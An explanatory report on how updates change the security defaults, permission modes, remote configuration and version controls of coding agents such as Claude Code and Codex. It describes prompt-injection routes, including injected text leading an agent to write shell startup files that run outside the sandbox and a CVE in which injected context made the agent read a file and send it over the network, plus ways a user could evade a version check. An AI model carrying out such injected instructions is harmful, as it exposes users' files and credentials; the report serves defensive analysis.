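| CVE-2026-55607 (Claude Code) | 2.1.163, between June 3 and 8, 2026 | July 24, 2026 | About 7 weeks |
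| CVE-2025-61260 (Codex) | 0.23.0, summer 2025 | April 14, 2026 | More than 6 months |

Anthropic presumably delays the details on purpose, so that most copies have updated before they come out. This protects people who update automatically, but not a company that keeps Claude Code at a chosen version and relies on advisories to decide when to update, because attackers see each advisory on the same day the company does. Better notices can't solve this problem, since any public warning also reaches attackers.

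Scanners may also miss many installations. The advisories list the affected software as an npm package, and a scanner that looks for npm packages would probably not detect a copy from Anthropic's native installer. To find these copies, organisations need to list the programs on each machine as well as the packages in each project.

The changelog is still the fastest source, but it isn't easy to use. Anthropic groups its entries for October 30 to November 10, 2026, under headings such as "Added" and "Changed", with no heading for security changes, and the page collapses long lists of bug fixes. The extension of path checks to "/bin/cp" appears next to advice on typefaces in a list of about two dozen lines for that day.

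People who update automatically need notice too, because an update doesn't undo a leak that has already happened. Until version 2.1.153, Claude Code could send a user's personal Anthropic login token to their company's gateway, a server that many organisations place between their developers and the model. Gateways commonly log what they receive, so Pik advises companies that ran one to search their logs and replace the tokens. In August 2026, Anthropic fixed a leak in the other direction, in which Claude Code sent Anthropic the keys for other companies' gateways.

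An update stops such a leak but can't take back a credential that has already leaked. A developer whose copy updated overnight has no reason to check for leaked credentials unless somebody tells them about the flaw. Guan makes the same criticism of an earlier flaw, which for five weeks in 2025 made Claude Code's sandbox allow all network traffic when it was set to block it. Anthropic attached the CVE to a software library inside Claude Code that few users have heard of, and teams that had relied on the setting weren't told that it had failed.

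### Who is behind, and by how much?

Pik argues that the most careful organisations miss the most fixes. Companies that vet each version before giving it to their developers fall behind during the review, and regulated or isolated sites may turn updates off. CyberScoop reports that developers typically wait a week or more to update because new releases often bring stability problems. Some security teams told Pik that they don't want to install a version until it has run somewhere else.

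Flaws in managed policy don't affect solo developers, who have no such policy. The organisations that do have one are also the most likely to hold updates back, so a fault like the malformed entry probably lasts longest in the organisations it affects.

It is not publicly known how many installations lag or by how much. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish a breakdown of the versions in use. The ecosyste.ms page *@anthropic-ai/claude-code* recorded 34.9 million npm downloads in a month in early 2026, without a split by version. Download totals also don't correspond to users. Amplifying, which tracks npm downloads of coding agents, points out that npm totals omit installations through Anthropic's native installer. A build server that reinstalls the program for every job can also account for thousands of downloads by itself.

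One small source, mise, gives download counts by version. Developers use mise to install and switch between command-line tools. On June 13, 2026, when the newest Claude Code release was 2.1.177, mise's *claude* page listed 2.1.85 as the most downloaded version, with 4,562 downloads, more than twice as many as any other version. Version 2.1.85 is older than every fix in Pik's table.

This evidence is limited because the count probably covers the whole period since each version came out, and so includes people who downloaded 2.1.85 in March, when it was new. A single team whose build servers always install that version could also have produced the lead. In mise's second listing for the same program, the top five versions range from 2.1.81 to 2.1.150, and their download counts differ by at most 59. Such similar counts look more like the result of automated downloading than of people choosing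 versions.

The firmest evidence of delay comes from container images, whose contents anyone can inspect. ecosyste.ms' *Package Usage : npm : @anthropic-ai/claude-code* lists three public images that include Claude Code. One is the default workspace image of Gitpod, which hosts development environments. Its January 16, 2026 version still contained Claude Code 1.0.90, four months after Anthropic published its advisory for CVE-2025-58764, which affects every version before 1.0.105. A January image from another publisher contained 1.0.108, which has that fix but not the one for CVE-2026-25723.

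The Gitpod example also shows that rebuilding an image isn't always enough. Gitpod produced a new image in January, but the copy of Claude Code inside it was months old, perhaps because the build instructions specified a fixed version. Anthropic's one known forced update didn't help either, because it covered only versions before 1.0.24 (GitLab, 2025).

People have downloaded this image more than 20 million times, but that figure includes everyone who used the workspace, many of whom may never have started Claude Code. Those who did may have received an update once it was running. Three images can't represent all installations, and none of them covers laptops. The providers could probably make a much better estimate from their own records, because nearly every copy of the harness contacts their servers each time someone uses it.

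## How do updates change an agent's defaults and permissions?

Updates that repair a harness's permission checks can also change the policy those checks enforce. In a new version, a provider can start or stop requiring the user's approval for an action. Anthropic did both with Claude Code in 2026 and reversed some of the changes within days.

### Asking before writing files that run code

"Accept edits" mode lets Claude Code edit files without asking, which is reasonable for source code because the user can read it before running it. But some files contain commands that run automatically, such as ".zshenv", a shell startup file that runs every time the user opens a terminal. If a prompt injection gets the model to add a line to that file, the line will run later, outside the harness, with no permission prompt or sandbox.

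In version 2.1.160, released at the beginning of June 2026, Anthropic made Claude Code ask before writing certain files, even in accept-edits mode. Anthropic says the protected set covers shell startup files, git's configuration folder and the configuration of build tools, which can name other commands to run. Users could not get the new prompts without the rest of the release. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.159 to v2.1.160 Major Updates* (2026) reports that the same version changed the keyword that starts an automated workflow from "workflow" to "ultracode".

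Anthropic could have made the prompts optional, but an option protects only the people who look for it. Suppose one user in ten ever opens the settings. Optional prompts would protect at most those users, while a new default would also reach the other nine in ten. When a provider loosens a default, the users who never open the settings bear the added risk.

Stricter rules can also block commands that users need. In version 2.1.259, Anthropic began applying users' bans on reading certain files to shell commands as well. If a user had forbidden Claude to read folders named "build", Claude could no longer run "npm run build", an ordinary command for compiling a project. Anthropic withdrew the change on September 3, 2026. On August 14, it had withdrawn a stricter check on commands that take their input from a file, one day after announcing it, and on September 15 it undid part of another tightening.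 Because an automatic update can stop every user's builds overnight, the provider has a reason to reverse such changes quickly.

### How auto mode became the default

When Anthropic introduced auto mode on March 24, 2026, Claude Code asked users by default to approve every file write and shell command. Anthropic called these defaults "purposefully conservative", and according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), they prevented users from starting a large task and walking away. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the riskier actions instead. Six months later, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

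| Date in 2026 | Who could use auto mode, or started in it | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| March 24 | Team plan, as a research preview | No |
| May 30 | Customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft | No, they had to set a variable |
| July 10 | All users | No |
| August | Interactive sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans | Yes |
| September 25 to 28 | Interactive sessions on every plan and provider | Yes |
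| September 29 | Scripted runs through other cloud providers or with telemetry off | Yes |
| October 16 | The same scripted runs | No, they went back to Manual mode |

Anthropic (2026) limited the May version to two of its models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The August change required version 2.1.228 on Mac and Linux, or 2.1.233 on Windows, so users with older versions kept the old default until they updated. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start in Manual mode.

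The October reversal applied to runs started by a script, often with nobody watching. In Manual mode, Claude Code denies any action in these runs that would need approval, unless the user has set up another way to approve it. A script could therefore have started relying on the classifier at the end of September and had some of its actions denied from mid-October, even if its owner never edited it.

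Anthropic also encouraged people to switch to auto mode. From August 26, the permission prompt for a shell command included an option that approved the command and moved the session to auto mode. From September 23, a usage report estimated how many of the user's recent prompts auto mode could have handled. Users who had chosen another starting mode kept it, but Claude Code showed many of them a one-time question about changing it. Until a fix on August 28, the question could appear while someone was typing, and pressing Enter to send a message could answer it by accident.

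Whether the new default loosens control depends on how the user handled permission prompts before. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives two reasons for the change: it allows longer autonomous work, and it catches more dangerous commands. The second reason is plausible for someone who used to approve everything. Auto mode also suspends a user's broadest "allow" rules, such as one that approves every shell command, and sends those commands to the classifier. But for a developer who read each prompt and refused bad commands, the update replaced that review with a model that Anthropic says does not guarantee safety.

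It is hard to know how many users were careful. Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* attributes to Anthropic the finding that users approve 93% of permission prompts. Users may be approving without reading, but 93% would also be the right approval rate if 93% of the actions were harmless. The figure doesn't show whether the actions they refused were the harmful ones.

The classifier's rules have kept changing. In September 2026, Anthropic added rules against fetching a cloud server's own credentials, scanning neighbouring containers and posting links whose addresses contain private content. These additions tightened the mode in some respects shortly after Anthropic had made it the default for most subscribers.

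It also changed the effect of the June prompts. Anthropic has kept the protection it added in version 2.1.160, but most new sessions now run in auto mode, where the classifier model decides whether Claude may write to a shell startup file and the user normally sees no prompt.

OpenAI's Codex uses automatic review only if the user asks for it. According to Revdoku's *Claude Code YOLO Mode*, the most permissive setup requires two explicit options, one to remove the sandbox and one to turn off approvals, after which the terminal can show the label "YOLO mode".

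### Changes to the mode that skips checks

Claude Code has a comparable setup, called bypass mode, for people who don't want to be asked for permission. Updates have both added and removed exceptions to it. According to TrueFoundry, version 2.1.78 made Claude Code ask before writing to a few protected folders even in this mode. By May 1, 2026, Matins (2026), a digest of software changes, reported that those prompts were gone and that only catastrophic deletions still triggered one. These are secondary accounts, but Anthropic's current documentation confirms that bypass mode allows writes to protected files without asking.

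In October 2026, with version 2.1.311, Anthropic let users turn off the deletion prompt as well, by setting the variable CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS before they start Claude Code. A command that deletes the user's entire home directory can then run without confirmation. The variable works only in bypass mode, and it has no effect if a project's settings file sets it, so a malicious project can't turn off the prompt that way. Claude Code prints a line at startup when the variable is set.

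This loosening affects far fewer people than the change to auto mode, because users keep the prompt unless they take two deliberate steps. Morph reports that bypass mode has become stricter in other respects, requiring approval for a few more actions since version 2.1.326 on November 16.

### The spring 2026 quality complaints

The most detailed public account of a default going wrong concerns the quality of Claude Code's work, not its permissions. From early March 2026, users complained that the agent had become worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, independent developer Willison (2026) concludes that the complaints had a real basis and that the harness was at fault, not the models. Anthropic's own account, which has the same title, traces the complaints to three separate changes.

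On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which determines how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At the high setting, the program sometimes appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Users objected to this tradeoff, and Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7.

On March 26, Anthropic shipped a change meant to make idle sessions cheaper to resume. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the harness was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once. A bug made the harness clear it on every later turn, so Claude kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier steps. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10 in version 2.1.101.

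The last change, on April 16, instructed the model to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss, but a broader set of tests that Anthropic ran during the investigation showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

Each fault reached different users at different times, so the complaints looked like random variation, and Anthropic couldn't reproduce the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments made the memory bug harder to find. One of them, a change in how the program displays the model's reasoning, hid the bug in most terminal sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, longer than it took to ship the correction. A provider can't correct a default until it knows that the default is wrong.

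The episode is also direct evidence of how strongly defaults influence users. Anthropic explained the lower effort level, medium, in a dialog and added startup notices and a visible selector, but most users kept the medium setting. Some may have preferred it. However, Anthropic reversed the change after customers said they wanted the higher setting, so keeping a default is poor evidence that a user agrees with it.

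Anthropic has since promised to test every change to Claude Code's instructions on each model, to have more staff use the public build, and to wait before gradually releasing any change that might reduce quality. Gradual release limits how many people a bad default reaches, but it would also delay a good correction if Anthropic released it the same way.

### Settings that change without a new version

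Some of a harness's behaviour depends on remote configuration, the settings it fetches from a server. In Claude Code, much of this configuration consists of feature flags, which are switches in the installed program that Anthropic's servers can set. If the harness fetches no flags, each switch keeps the default built into that version.

Flags let a provider ship code first and turn it on later. Anthropic shipped the code for its server-side review of auto mode actions in an update, but has turned the review on in stages. A copy that already had the code could therefore start sending its actions to the server for review without another update. Two people with the same version can also see different behaviour on the same day.

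A flag's setting can depend on the user's account, which can cause errors. In August 2026, Anthropic fixed a bug in which sessions that began with an expired login fetched flags without considering the user's subscription. The bug caused some Max plan customers to see a request to turn on paid usage for a model, even though the program on their machines was the same as in sessions that worked.

Anthropic doesn't appear to publish how often a session fetches its flags. It does give an interval for another kind of remote content, the skills (packaged instructions for particular tasks) that users have enabled on their Claude accounts. Since October 7, Claude Code has checked for changes to these about every 40 minutes while no session is in use, instead of every 10. Some remote decisions last for a whole session. If the server marks auto mode as unavailable for a session, the mode stays off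 until that session ends, even if Anthropic turns it back on in the meantime.

| Setting | Who decides it | How it reaches the machine | Does turning off updates stop changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in default | Anthropic | Inside a new version | Yes |
| Feature flag | Anthropic | The harness fetches it from Anthropic's servers | No |
| Model settings for cloud customers | Anthropic | The harness fetches a signed file | No |
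| Server-managed settings | The employer | The harness fetches them through Anthropic's servers | No |

A user who turns off automatic updates thus freezes the program but not all of its behaviour, because it can still fetch flags. Turning off telemetry stops the fetching, and since November 6, 2026, users have also been able to stop it with a variable that doesn't affect telemetry. Sessions that reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft don't fetch flags, but since October 26 they have loaded model settings from Anthropic's download server unless the customer turns this off with another variable.

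Declining remote configuration has drawbacks. When flags are off in auto mode, Claude Code now asks about or denies actions that the server can't check, where it used to fall back on its own classifier requests. Users can restore that fallback with another variable. Users who decline remote configuration also miss out on fast fixes, because a provider can turn off a faulty feature with a flag much faster than it can get a new version running everywhere.

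### Settings from an employer

An employer's server-managed settings also arrive over the network, but the employer chooses them and Anthropic only delivers them. For example, an administrator can forbid auto mode for the whole organisation, and since version 2.1.251 this also turns off auto mode in sessions that are already running.

Anthropic still decides how the employer's instructions reach the developer, and it used updates to change this three times in about two months. On August 28, 2026, it extended the developer's approval requirement to employer settings that weaken the sandbox or route its traffic through the employer's own proxy. On September 3, it exempted the employer's standing instructions to the model. On October 31, it removed the approval prompt for Team and Enterprise logins and made Claude Code reject any stored copy of the settings that it couldn't verify. The verification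 protects against forged settings, but developers on those logins can no longer object to genuine ones before they apply.

An update can also change what an employer's existing settings do. Employers can supply a list of outside tools for Claude Code and keep a separate allowlist of permitted tools. Until September 2, the allowlist also filtered the tools the employer supplied. After that date, it applied only to tools that users add, so an employer-supplied tool that the allowlist had blocked could start loading after an upgrade.

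Version 2.1.193 made a similar change to logging. Anthropic added logging of the model's answers and tied it to the setting for logging users' prompts. Organisations that already logged prompts began to collect answers too, unless an administrator noticed the release note and set a variable to prevent it. Developers whose sessions were logged may not have known about the change.

### Did users agree to the change?

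A developer who installed Claude Code in early 2026 agreed to use a program that asked before it ran a command. By October, after automatic updates, the same installation could start sessions in which a classifier, rather than the developer, made most of the decisions about which commands to run.

The argument for central changes is that they protect people who don't follow security news. The June prompts protected users who had never considered that a startup file could run code, and asking each user first would have left most of them exposed. A provider also learns things that no individual user can, such as which commands attackers are currently using. Consent to individual actions means little if people approve them without reading.

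These arguments support tightening defaults better than loosening them. A stricter default that proves wrong usually causes a broken build or an extra question, which the user notices, while a looser one can leave the user exposed without any visible sign. A provider therefore has a good reason to act quickly and without asking when it adds a check. Allowing longer unattended tasks is a convenience, so the provider can wait for the user's answer.

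Anthropic's handling of auto mode partly answered the objection. Claude Code showed a notice the first time the new default applied, kept any starting mode that the user had saved, and lets users return to Manual mode with one setting. This is adequate for people who had already chosen a mode, but everyone else got a single notice at the top of a terminal session. The spring episode suggests that most users keep the default even after repeated notices.

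An update can override even a user's explicit choice. On November 9, Anthropic switched users who had saved Fable 5.1 as their model to its newest Fable model. The switch was immediate on individual plans and required the organisation's permission on company plans. Users can restore the older model with a command. On the same day, Anthropic removed permission prompts for actions taken by "mods", plugins that can alter Claude Code's deeper behaviour, even where the user has written a rule requiring a prompt. In auto mode and bypass mode, mods that Claude writes also turn on without a prompt.

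Rules that forbid an action still apply to mods, as does the organisation's policy, and in auto mode the classifier reviews Claude's attempt to save a mod in the folder reserved for them. But the update narrowed what an "ask" rule covers. The consent objection is hardest to answer here, because a user who wrote such a rule had actively stated a preference in the clearest form the program offers.

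Users can't install the fixes and decline the policy changes as a group, because both of Claude Code's release tracks deliver them together. Someone who wants the November fixes but the October rules has to find each changed default in the changelog and set it back by hand, if a setting for it exists.

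## Can a user refuse an update, and can a provider insist on one?

A user who objects to something in a Claude Code release can refuse the whole release without Anthropic's agreement, because one line in a settings file stops automatic updates. But an employer can impose version limits that the user can't change, and in 2025 and 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each took steps that stopped old copies of their agents from starting.

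### Turning off the updater

Two settings in Claude Code limit updates. DISABLE_AUTOUPDATER stops the background check, but the user can still install a new version with "claude update" or "claude install". DISABLE_UPDATES also blocks those commands. Anthropic recommends DISABLE_UPDATES for organisations that distribute Claude Code themselves and need everyone to stay on the version they supply.

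DISABLE_AUTOUPDATER is usually enough for a developer working alone, because they can still easily get a fix by typing "claude update". It is too weak for an administrator who wants a whole team on one version, because any developer who types that command will leave that version.

Neither switch selects a version. To pin Claude Code, or hold it at a chosen version, a user gives the native installer a version number, such as 2.1.89, instead of a release track, and then turns off the updater. If the updater stays on, the user may be running a newer version the next day.

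The people who package software for a package manager sometimes turn off automatic updates on the user's behalf. In nixpkgs, the catalogue of the Nix package manager, each program has a build recipe that specifies its exact version. A program that replaced itself would no longer match its recipe, so the packagers made Claude Code always start with the variable DISABLE_AUTOUPDATER set. Anthropic had not documented the variable at the time, and the packagers warned in a comment in the recipe that it might stop working.

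An update can also fail even if no one refuses it. Many companies run security software that scans each new program before letting it start. Until version 2.1.162, "claude update" reported a failure if this scan took more than five seconds, so machines with slow scanners could stay on old versions even though their owners wanted the new ones.

### Why people pin a version

One reason to pin a version is reproducibility, meaning that the same inputs give the same result. Suppose a build server uses a coding agent to repair failing tests, and one morning the repairs get worse. If the harness updated overnight, the team has to work out whether its own code or the update caused the change. Pinning rules out a harness update, but it doesn't make the agent fully reproducible, because the provider can still change the model and the remote configuration.

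Regressions, where a new version breaks something that used to work, are a more pressing reason. From version 2.1.154, Claude Code changed the location of temporary files for every command it ran, when it should have done so only for commands in the sandbox. Commands then failed under the build tool Bazel and in some projects written in Go, according to the release notes in *anthropics/claude-code v2.1.163*. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.163.

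A team with broken builds could have gone back to 2.1.153 in the meantime, but the team would have lost a fix in 2.1.154 that stopped one invalid entry from disabling an organisation's entire managed policy. No release had both that fix and the fix for the builds until 2.1.163.

Large organisations often pin a version because their change control procedures require someone to test and approve each change before it reaches working machines. Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.162 to v2.1.165 Major Updates*, counts 51 changes in three releases over three days. Several closed gaps in permission rules. For example, a rule against reading the user's Desktop folder had not stopped shell commands that referred to the home directory as "$HOME". Ishikawa advises organisations to test these versions before deploying them, because actions that were previously allowed may now trigger a prompt or be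 refused.

Some networks can prevent automatic updates regardless of the settings. A harness with a self-hosted model can run on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside, but someone has to bring in each new version by hand. A company may also let its developers reach the model through an approved gateway while blocking the server that offers downloads.

These are all reasonable grounds for controlling when a version changes, but weaker grounds for never changing it. A pinned copy also keeps every flaw in its version. A team that pins a version because of a regression can update once the regression is fixed, but only if someone remembers why the pin is there.

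### How employers set version limits

An employer can override the user's choice through managed settings. Claude Code's minimumVersion setting stops the updater from installing anything older than a given version, mainly to prevent downgrades. A copy that is already older than the minimum still starts. Claude Code sets the minimum automatically when users move to the stable track but keep their current version, and clears it when they return to latest.

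On June 4, 2026, in version 2.1.163, Anthropic added two managed settings that let an employer limit which versions of Claude Code its developers may run. The requiredMinimumVersion setting specifies the oldest version allowed, and requiredMaximumVersion specifies the newest. If the installed version is outside that range, Claude Code does not start and directs the user to an approved version.

Suppose an employer has approved versions 2.1.200 to 2.1.210:

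| Installed version | If minimumVersion is 2.1.200 | If the required range is 2.1.200 to 2.1.210 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1.195 | Starts, and can update to the newest release | Refuses to start |
| 2.1.205 | Starts, and can update to the newest release | Starts, but won't update past 2.1.210 |
| 2.1.215 | Starts, and won't downgrade below 2.1.200 | Refuses to start |

Setting a minimum version also helps an employer enforce its other rules. Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)* describes a similar minimum for the company's command-line coding agent and recommends it when a policy depends on a fix or feature that older versions lack. Older versions also matter for Claude Code. Anthropic's *Managed settings* explains that employers can restrict which organisation's account developers log in with, and tells administrators to keep that rule in two places until every copy runs version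 2.1.299 or later. An administrator who has set 2.1.299 as the minimum can be much more confident that no older copy is still in use.

However, the floor doesn't end a session that is already running. Copies older than 2.1.163 don't contain the code that enforces the floor, so they presumably start as usual. An employer therefore has to find and replace those copies by other means before it can rely on the setting.

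An administrator can also cancel the minimum version by accident. Managed settings can come from Anthropic's servers, device-management software or a file on disk. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy and ignores most settings from the others. If a company keeps its version range in a file and later sends an unrelated rule through Anthropic's servers, Claude Code may ignore the range without warning, although its "/status" command lists the skipped source. Since version 2.1.242, administrators have been able to set Claude Code to combine the sources instead.

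A maximum allowed version needs more attention than a minimum. If Anthropic publishes a security fix in version 2.1.211, a maximum of 2.1.210 keeps the fix off every machine in the company until an administrator raises the limit.

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes "requirements" for Codex, which are rules that an administrator imposes and users can't override. They can restrict approvals, the sandbox, web search and connections to outside tools, but none of the rules it describes limits which version users can run. A company that wants to set a minimum version of Codex would probably have to control installation with device-management software.

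The requirements do let an employer lock individual features on or off. For example, an administrator can turn off Codex's ability to operate a browser or other programs, and Codex then rejects a user's attempt to turn it back on. The employer can accept new versions for their security fixes while keeping features it hasn't reviewed turned off. This removes some of the reasons for pinning. However, it works only where OpenAI has provided a switch, and Codex allows any feature that the administrator hasn't mentioned.

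These rules can also fail to arrive. When a Codex user signs in with a company account, the harness looks for a valid stored copy of the rules from OpenAI's servers. If it has none, it tries to fetch one, and if the fetch fails, Codex starts without the rules from that source. Rules in a file on the machine don't depend on the fetch, so an employer that can't accept this risk should put the important ones there.

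### How Anthropic forced an update

Anthropic can also set a minimum version for every user. The clearest evidence is its advisory for CVE-2025-55284, a flaw in the list of commands that Claude Code could run without the user's approval. The list was too broad, so an attacker who got text into the model's context could make Claude Code read a file and send its contents over the network. GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) reproduces the advisory, which gives 1.0.4 as the fixed version but adds that copies older than 1.0.24 are deprecated and "have been forced to update".

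The gap between 1.0.4 and 1.0.24 suggests that Anthropic forced the update for another reason. Version 1.0.24 fixed a different flaw, which Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) explains. Claude Code's extensions for code editors ran a small server on the user's machine that didn't check who was connecting. Any malicious website the user visited could connect to this server, read local files and, in some cases, run code. Snyk's *Improper Authorization Affecting @anthropic-ai/claude-code package, versions &gt;=0.2.116 &lt;1.0.24* (2025) lists the main npm package as affected too.

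Anthropic published its advisory for the extension flaw on June 23, 2025, and the one for CVE-2025-55284 on August 18. By then, a minimum version of 1.0.24 had excluded every version with the older flaw. If this minimum worked as intended, Anthropic could publish the details without telling attackers about a weakness that many users still had. Ordinary automatic updates can't ensure this, because some users always turn them off.

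A post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, *Claude needs to update and doesn't work when I do*, describes a forced update. When the user typed "claude", the program printed a message that version 1.0.22 had to be updated to 1.0.24 or higher, and then would not run.

This message also shows roughly how the version check worked. Version 1.0.22 is older than 1.0.24, so its code is unlikely to have contained that number. The installed program probably fetched the minimum version from Anthropic's servers at startup and compared it with its own. Anthropic had therefore put the check in an earlier release and could later raise the minimum without changing the installed code.

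The user ran "claude update" as instructed, and the updater reported a successful move to version 1.0.34. But typing "claude" again produced the same refusal, still for version 1.0.22. The machine probably had two copies of Claude Code, and the updater replaced the one that the command didn't start. Another user, who was also locked out by the minimum version after trying to update, solved the problem by uninstalling Claude Code and reinstalling it through npm.

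A user can't keep running a version below Anthropic's minimum by turning off the updater, because a startup check blocks that version whether or not a newer one has been downloaded. If DISABLE_UPDATES were also set, the suggested update command wouldn't work, and the user would have to wait for whoever supplies the program to provide a newer version. If an employer had set a maximum version and Anthropic raised its minimum above it, no version would start until the employer changed its setting.

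A determined user could probably get around the check, because it runs on the user's own machine. They could modify the program or prevent it from fetching the minimum version. If Anthropic delivers the minimum version as a feature flag, the variable that turns off flag fetching might also disable the check. Anthropic could still refuse to serve the old version.

Anthropic removed every vulnerable version of the editor extensions from the marketplaces that distribute them. This prevented new installations of those versions but left existing ones in place. Datadog reports that Visual Studio Code would then force the extension to update, but that the user still had to restart the extension, the editor or both.

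### Why OpenAI replaced its signing certificates

In 2026, OpenAI twice gave Mac users a deadline for updating Codex. It did so because of attacks on its software suppliers, not because of flaws in Codex.

The deadlines depended on code signing, which adds a cryptographic mark to a program so that an operating system can check who published it and whether anyone has altered it. OpenAI signs its Mac programs with a secret key, and a certificate identifies the key as OpenAI's. Apple adds a check called notarization, in which the publisher submits each program to Apple for approval. AppleInsider's *Another OpenAI hack puts ChatGPT Mac users on an update deadline* explains that macOS uses the certificate and the notarization to decide whether to trust, launch or block a program. An attacker with OpenAI's key could sign malware to make it appear to come from OpenAI.

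According to CPO Magazine, attackers deceived the lead maintainer of Axios, a widely used JavaScript library, with a fake web conference call and used his access to publish malicious versions, which stayed available for about three hours. On March 31, 2026, an automated workflow that OpenAI used to sign its Mac programs downloaded and ran a malicious version. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) says the workflow had access to the signing certificate and notarization credentials for ChatGPT, Codex and the Atlas browser.

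OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not stolen the certificate, based on the order of events, including when the malware ran and when the certificate entered the job. It found no altered OpenAI software and no program that an outsider had signed with its key. But it treated the certificate as compromised because it couldn't prove that nobody had a copy.

The workflow had been open to the attack because OpenAI had not pinned one of its parts to an exact version. The workflow referred to that part by a label that could point to new code at any time. OpenAI had also set no minimum age for the packages the workflow installed. Its build process had therefore accepted an automatic update that nobody had reviewed, which is what cautious organisations try to avoid when they pin Claude Code or Codex.

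OpenAI announced the problem on April 10 and said it would revoke the old certificate on May 8. Revoking a certificate cancels it before it expires, so macOS stops trusting programs signed with it. Version 0.119.0 of the Codex command-line program was the first with the new certificate, so Mac users with older versions had four weeks to update.

An attacker might hold the key during the wait, but OpenAI had already arranged with Apple to block new notarizations under the old certificate. A fake program would therefore lack notarization, and macOS would stop it unless the user deliberately bypassed the warning. Immediate revocation would have better protected people who ignore such warnings, but it would also have blocked genuine programs before their users had a chance to update. OpenAI promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it found any misuse.

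Five days after the May deadline, OpenAI announced that it would have to replace the certificates again. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that malware in another open-source library infected two employees' devices. The malware stole some credentials from source repositories the employees could open, and those repositories contained signing certificates.

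After the Axios incident, OpenAI had begun making its machines reject very new packages, but the two devices didn't have that protection yet. OpenAI revoked nothing immediately, for the same reason as before, and set a new deadline of June 12.

| | Axios | TanStack |
|---|---|---|
| Where the malware ran | The workflow that signs OpenAI's Mac programs | Two employees' devices |
| Signing material exposed | macOS | macOS, iOS, Windows and Android |
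| Announcement | April 10, 2026 | May 13, 2026 |
| Planned revocation | May 8, 2026 | June 12, 2026 |
| Oldest Codex command-line version with the replacement certificate | 0.119.0 | The first release after 0.130.0 |
| Who had to act | Mac users | Mac users |

The version numbers in OpenAI's two notices are easy to misread, because the April notice lists the earliest versions with the new certificate, whereas the May notice lists the last versions with the old one. A user who installed 0.119.0 to meet the first deadline had to update again for the second, and so did a user on 0.130.0.

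### Which old copies does revocation disable?

heise online's *Alleged malware* reports what happened on some Macs after the May revocation. When users opened an old copy of an OpenAI program, macOS said that it contained malware and moved it to the trash. Users reported this for ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas, and heise's editors saw it themselves with Atlas. Sometimes the warning appeared without the user opening anything, for example just after a restart. Current versions kept working.

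One part of OpenAI's notice had warned that revocation might block new downloads and programs opened for the first time, but the heise report shows that it also affected copies already installed. Users who had missed the notice learned about the deadline from a message that labelled a genuine program as malware, and they had to download the program again to continue using it.

The cases in the report involve desktop programs, so they don't show that macOS also blocked old copies of the Codex command-line program, although OpenAI had included it in the deadline. Developers often install command-line tools through npm or a script, and macOS may not check those tools as strictly as apps downloaded through a browser.

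Revocation didn't affect some other copies. OpenAI said that the Axios incident didn't affect Linux or Windows, and after the TanStack incident it told Windows users that they didn't need to do anything. A copy of Codex that a developer builds from the public source code doesn't have OpenAI's signature, so revoking OpenAI's certificate doesn't affect it. A Mac that is offline presumably can't learn about a revocation until it reconnects.

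A provider could in theory revoke a certificate to disable a dangerous version of its agent, but this would be crude, because a certificate usually covers many releases and revoking it disables the good ones along with the bad one. Revocation also does nothing about flaws in the versions that still run. A Mac user who chose 0.131.0 in June would have had the new certificate but still lacked the fix for Codex's "/diff" command, which arrived in 0.136.0. A startup check like Anthropic's is better suited to this purpose because it can set the cutoff at a specific version and works on every operating system.

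The certificate replacements show that a provider can make many people update at short notice when the operating system's owner cooperates. But they also forced developers who had good reason to pin Codex on a Mac to abandon a pinned version twice in about five weeks because of mistakes in OpenAI's own security.

### What European law requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software on the EU market. Its opening section lists "insufficient and inconsistent provision of security updates" among the problems the law should solve. The law favours automatic security updates but also lets users opt out of them.

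The requirement, as reproduced in Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions*, obliges manufacturers to ensure that security updates can address vulnerabilities. Where applicable, updates must install automatically by default and within an appropriate time. Manufacturers must also notify users of available updates, let them postpone updates temporarily and provide "a clear and easy-to-use opt-out mechanism". According to Prighter's *Annex I*, how these requirements apply to a product depends on the manufacturer's assessment of the product's risks.

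Most of the Act applies from December 11, 2027. According to Prighter, the rules for the bodies that assess products took effect earlier, on June 11, 2026, as did the duty to report severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities, on September 11, 2026. The requirement for automatic updates therefore did not apply to any of the forced updates of 2025 and 2026.

The Act covers products that a company supplies in the course of a commercial activity. Supplying a free product counts if the company intends to make money from it, for example by using the software as a platform for selling other services. This seems to include a free harness whose users pay for access to a model. The Act can also cover processing on the manufacturer's servers if the product needs it to perform one of its functions, so the hosted model may be covered too.

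The Act treats open-source software differently depending on whether its publisher makes money from it. It generally doesn't cover open-source programs that their publishers don't monetise, even if they release new versions regularly. Codex's public source code probably doesn't exempt OpenAI, because OpenAI earns money from people who use Codex with its models. People who only contribute code to somebody else's project have no obligations under the Act. Stewards, the Act's term for organisations that provide lasting support for open-source software intended for commercial use, face lighter rules than manufacturers.

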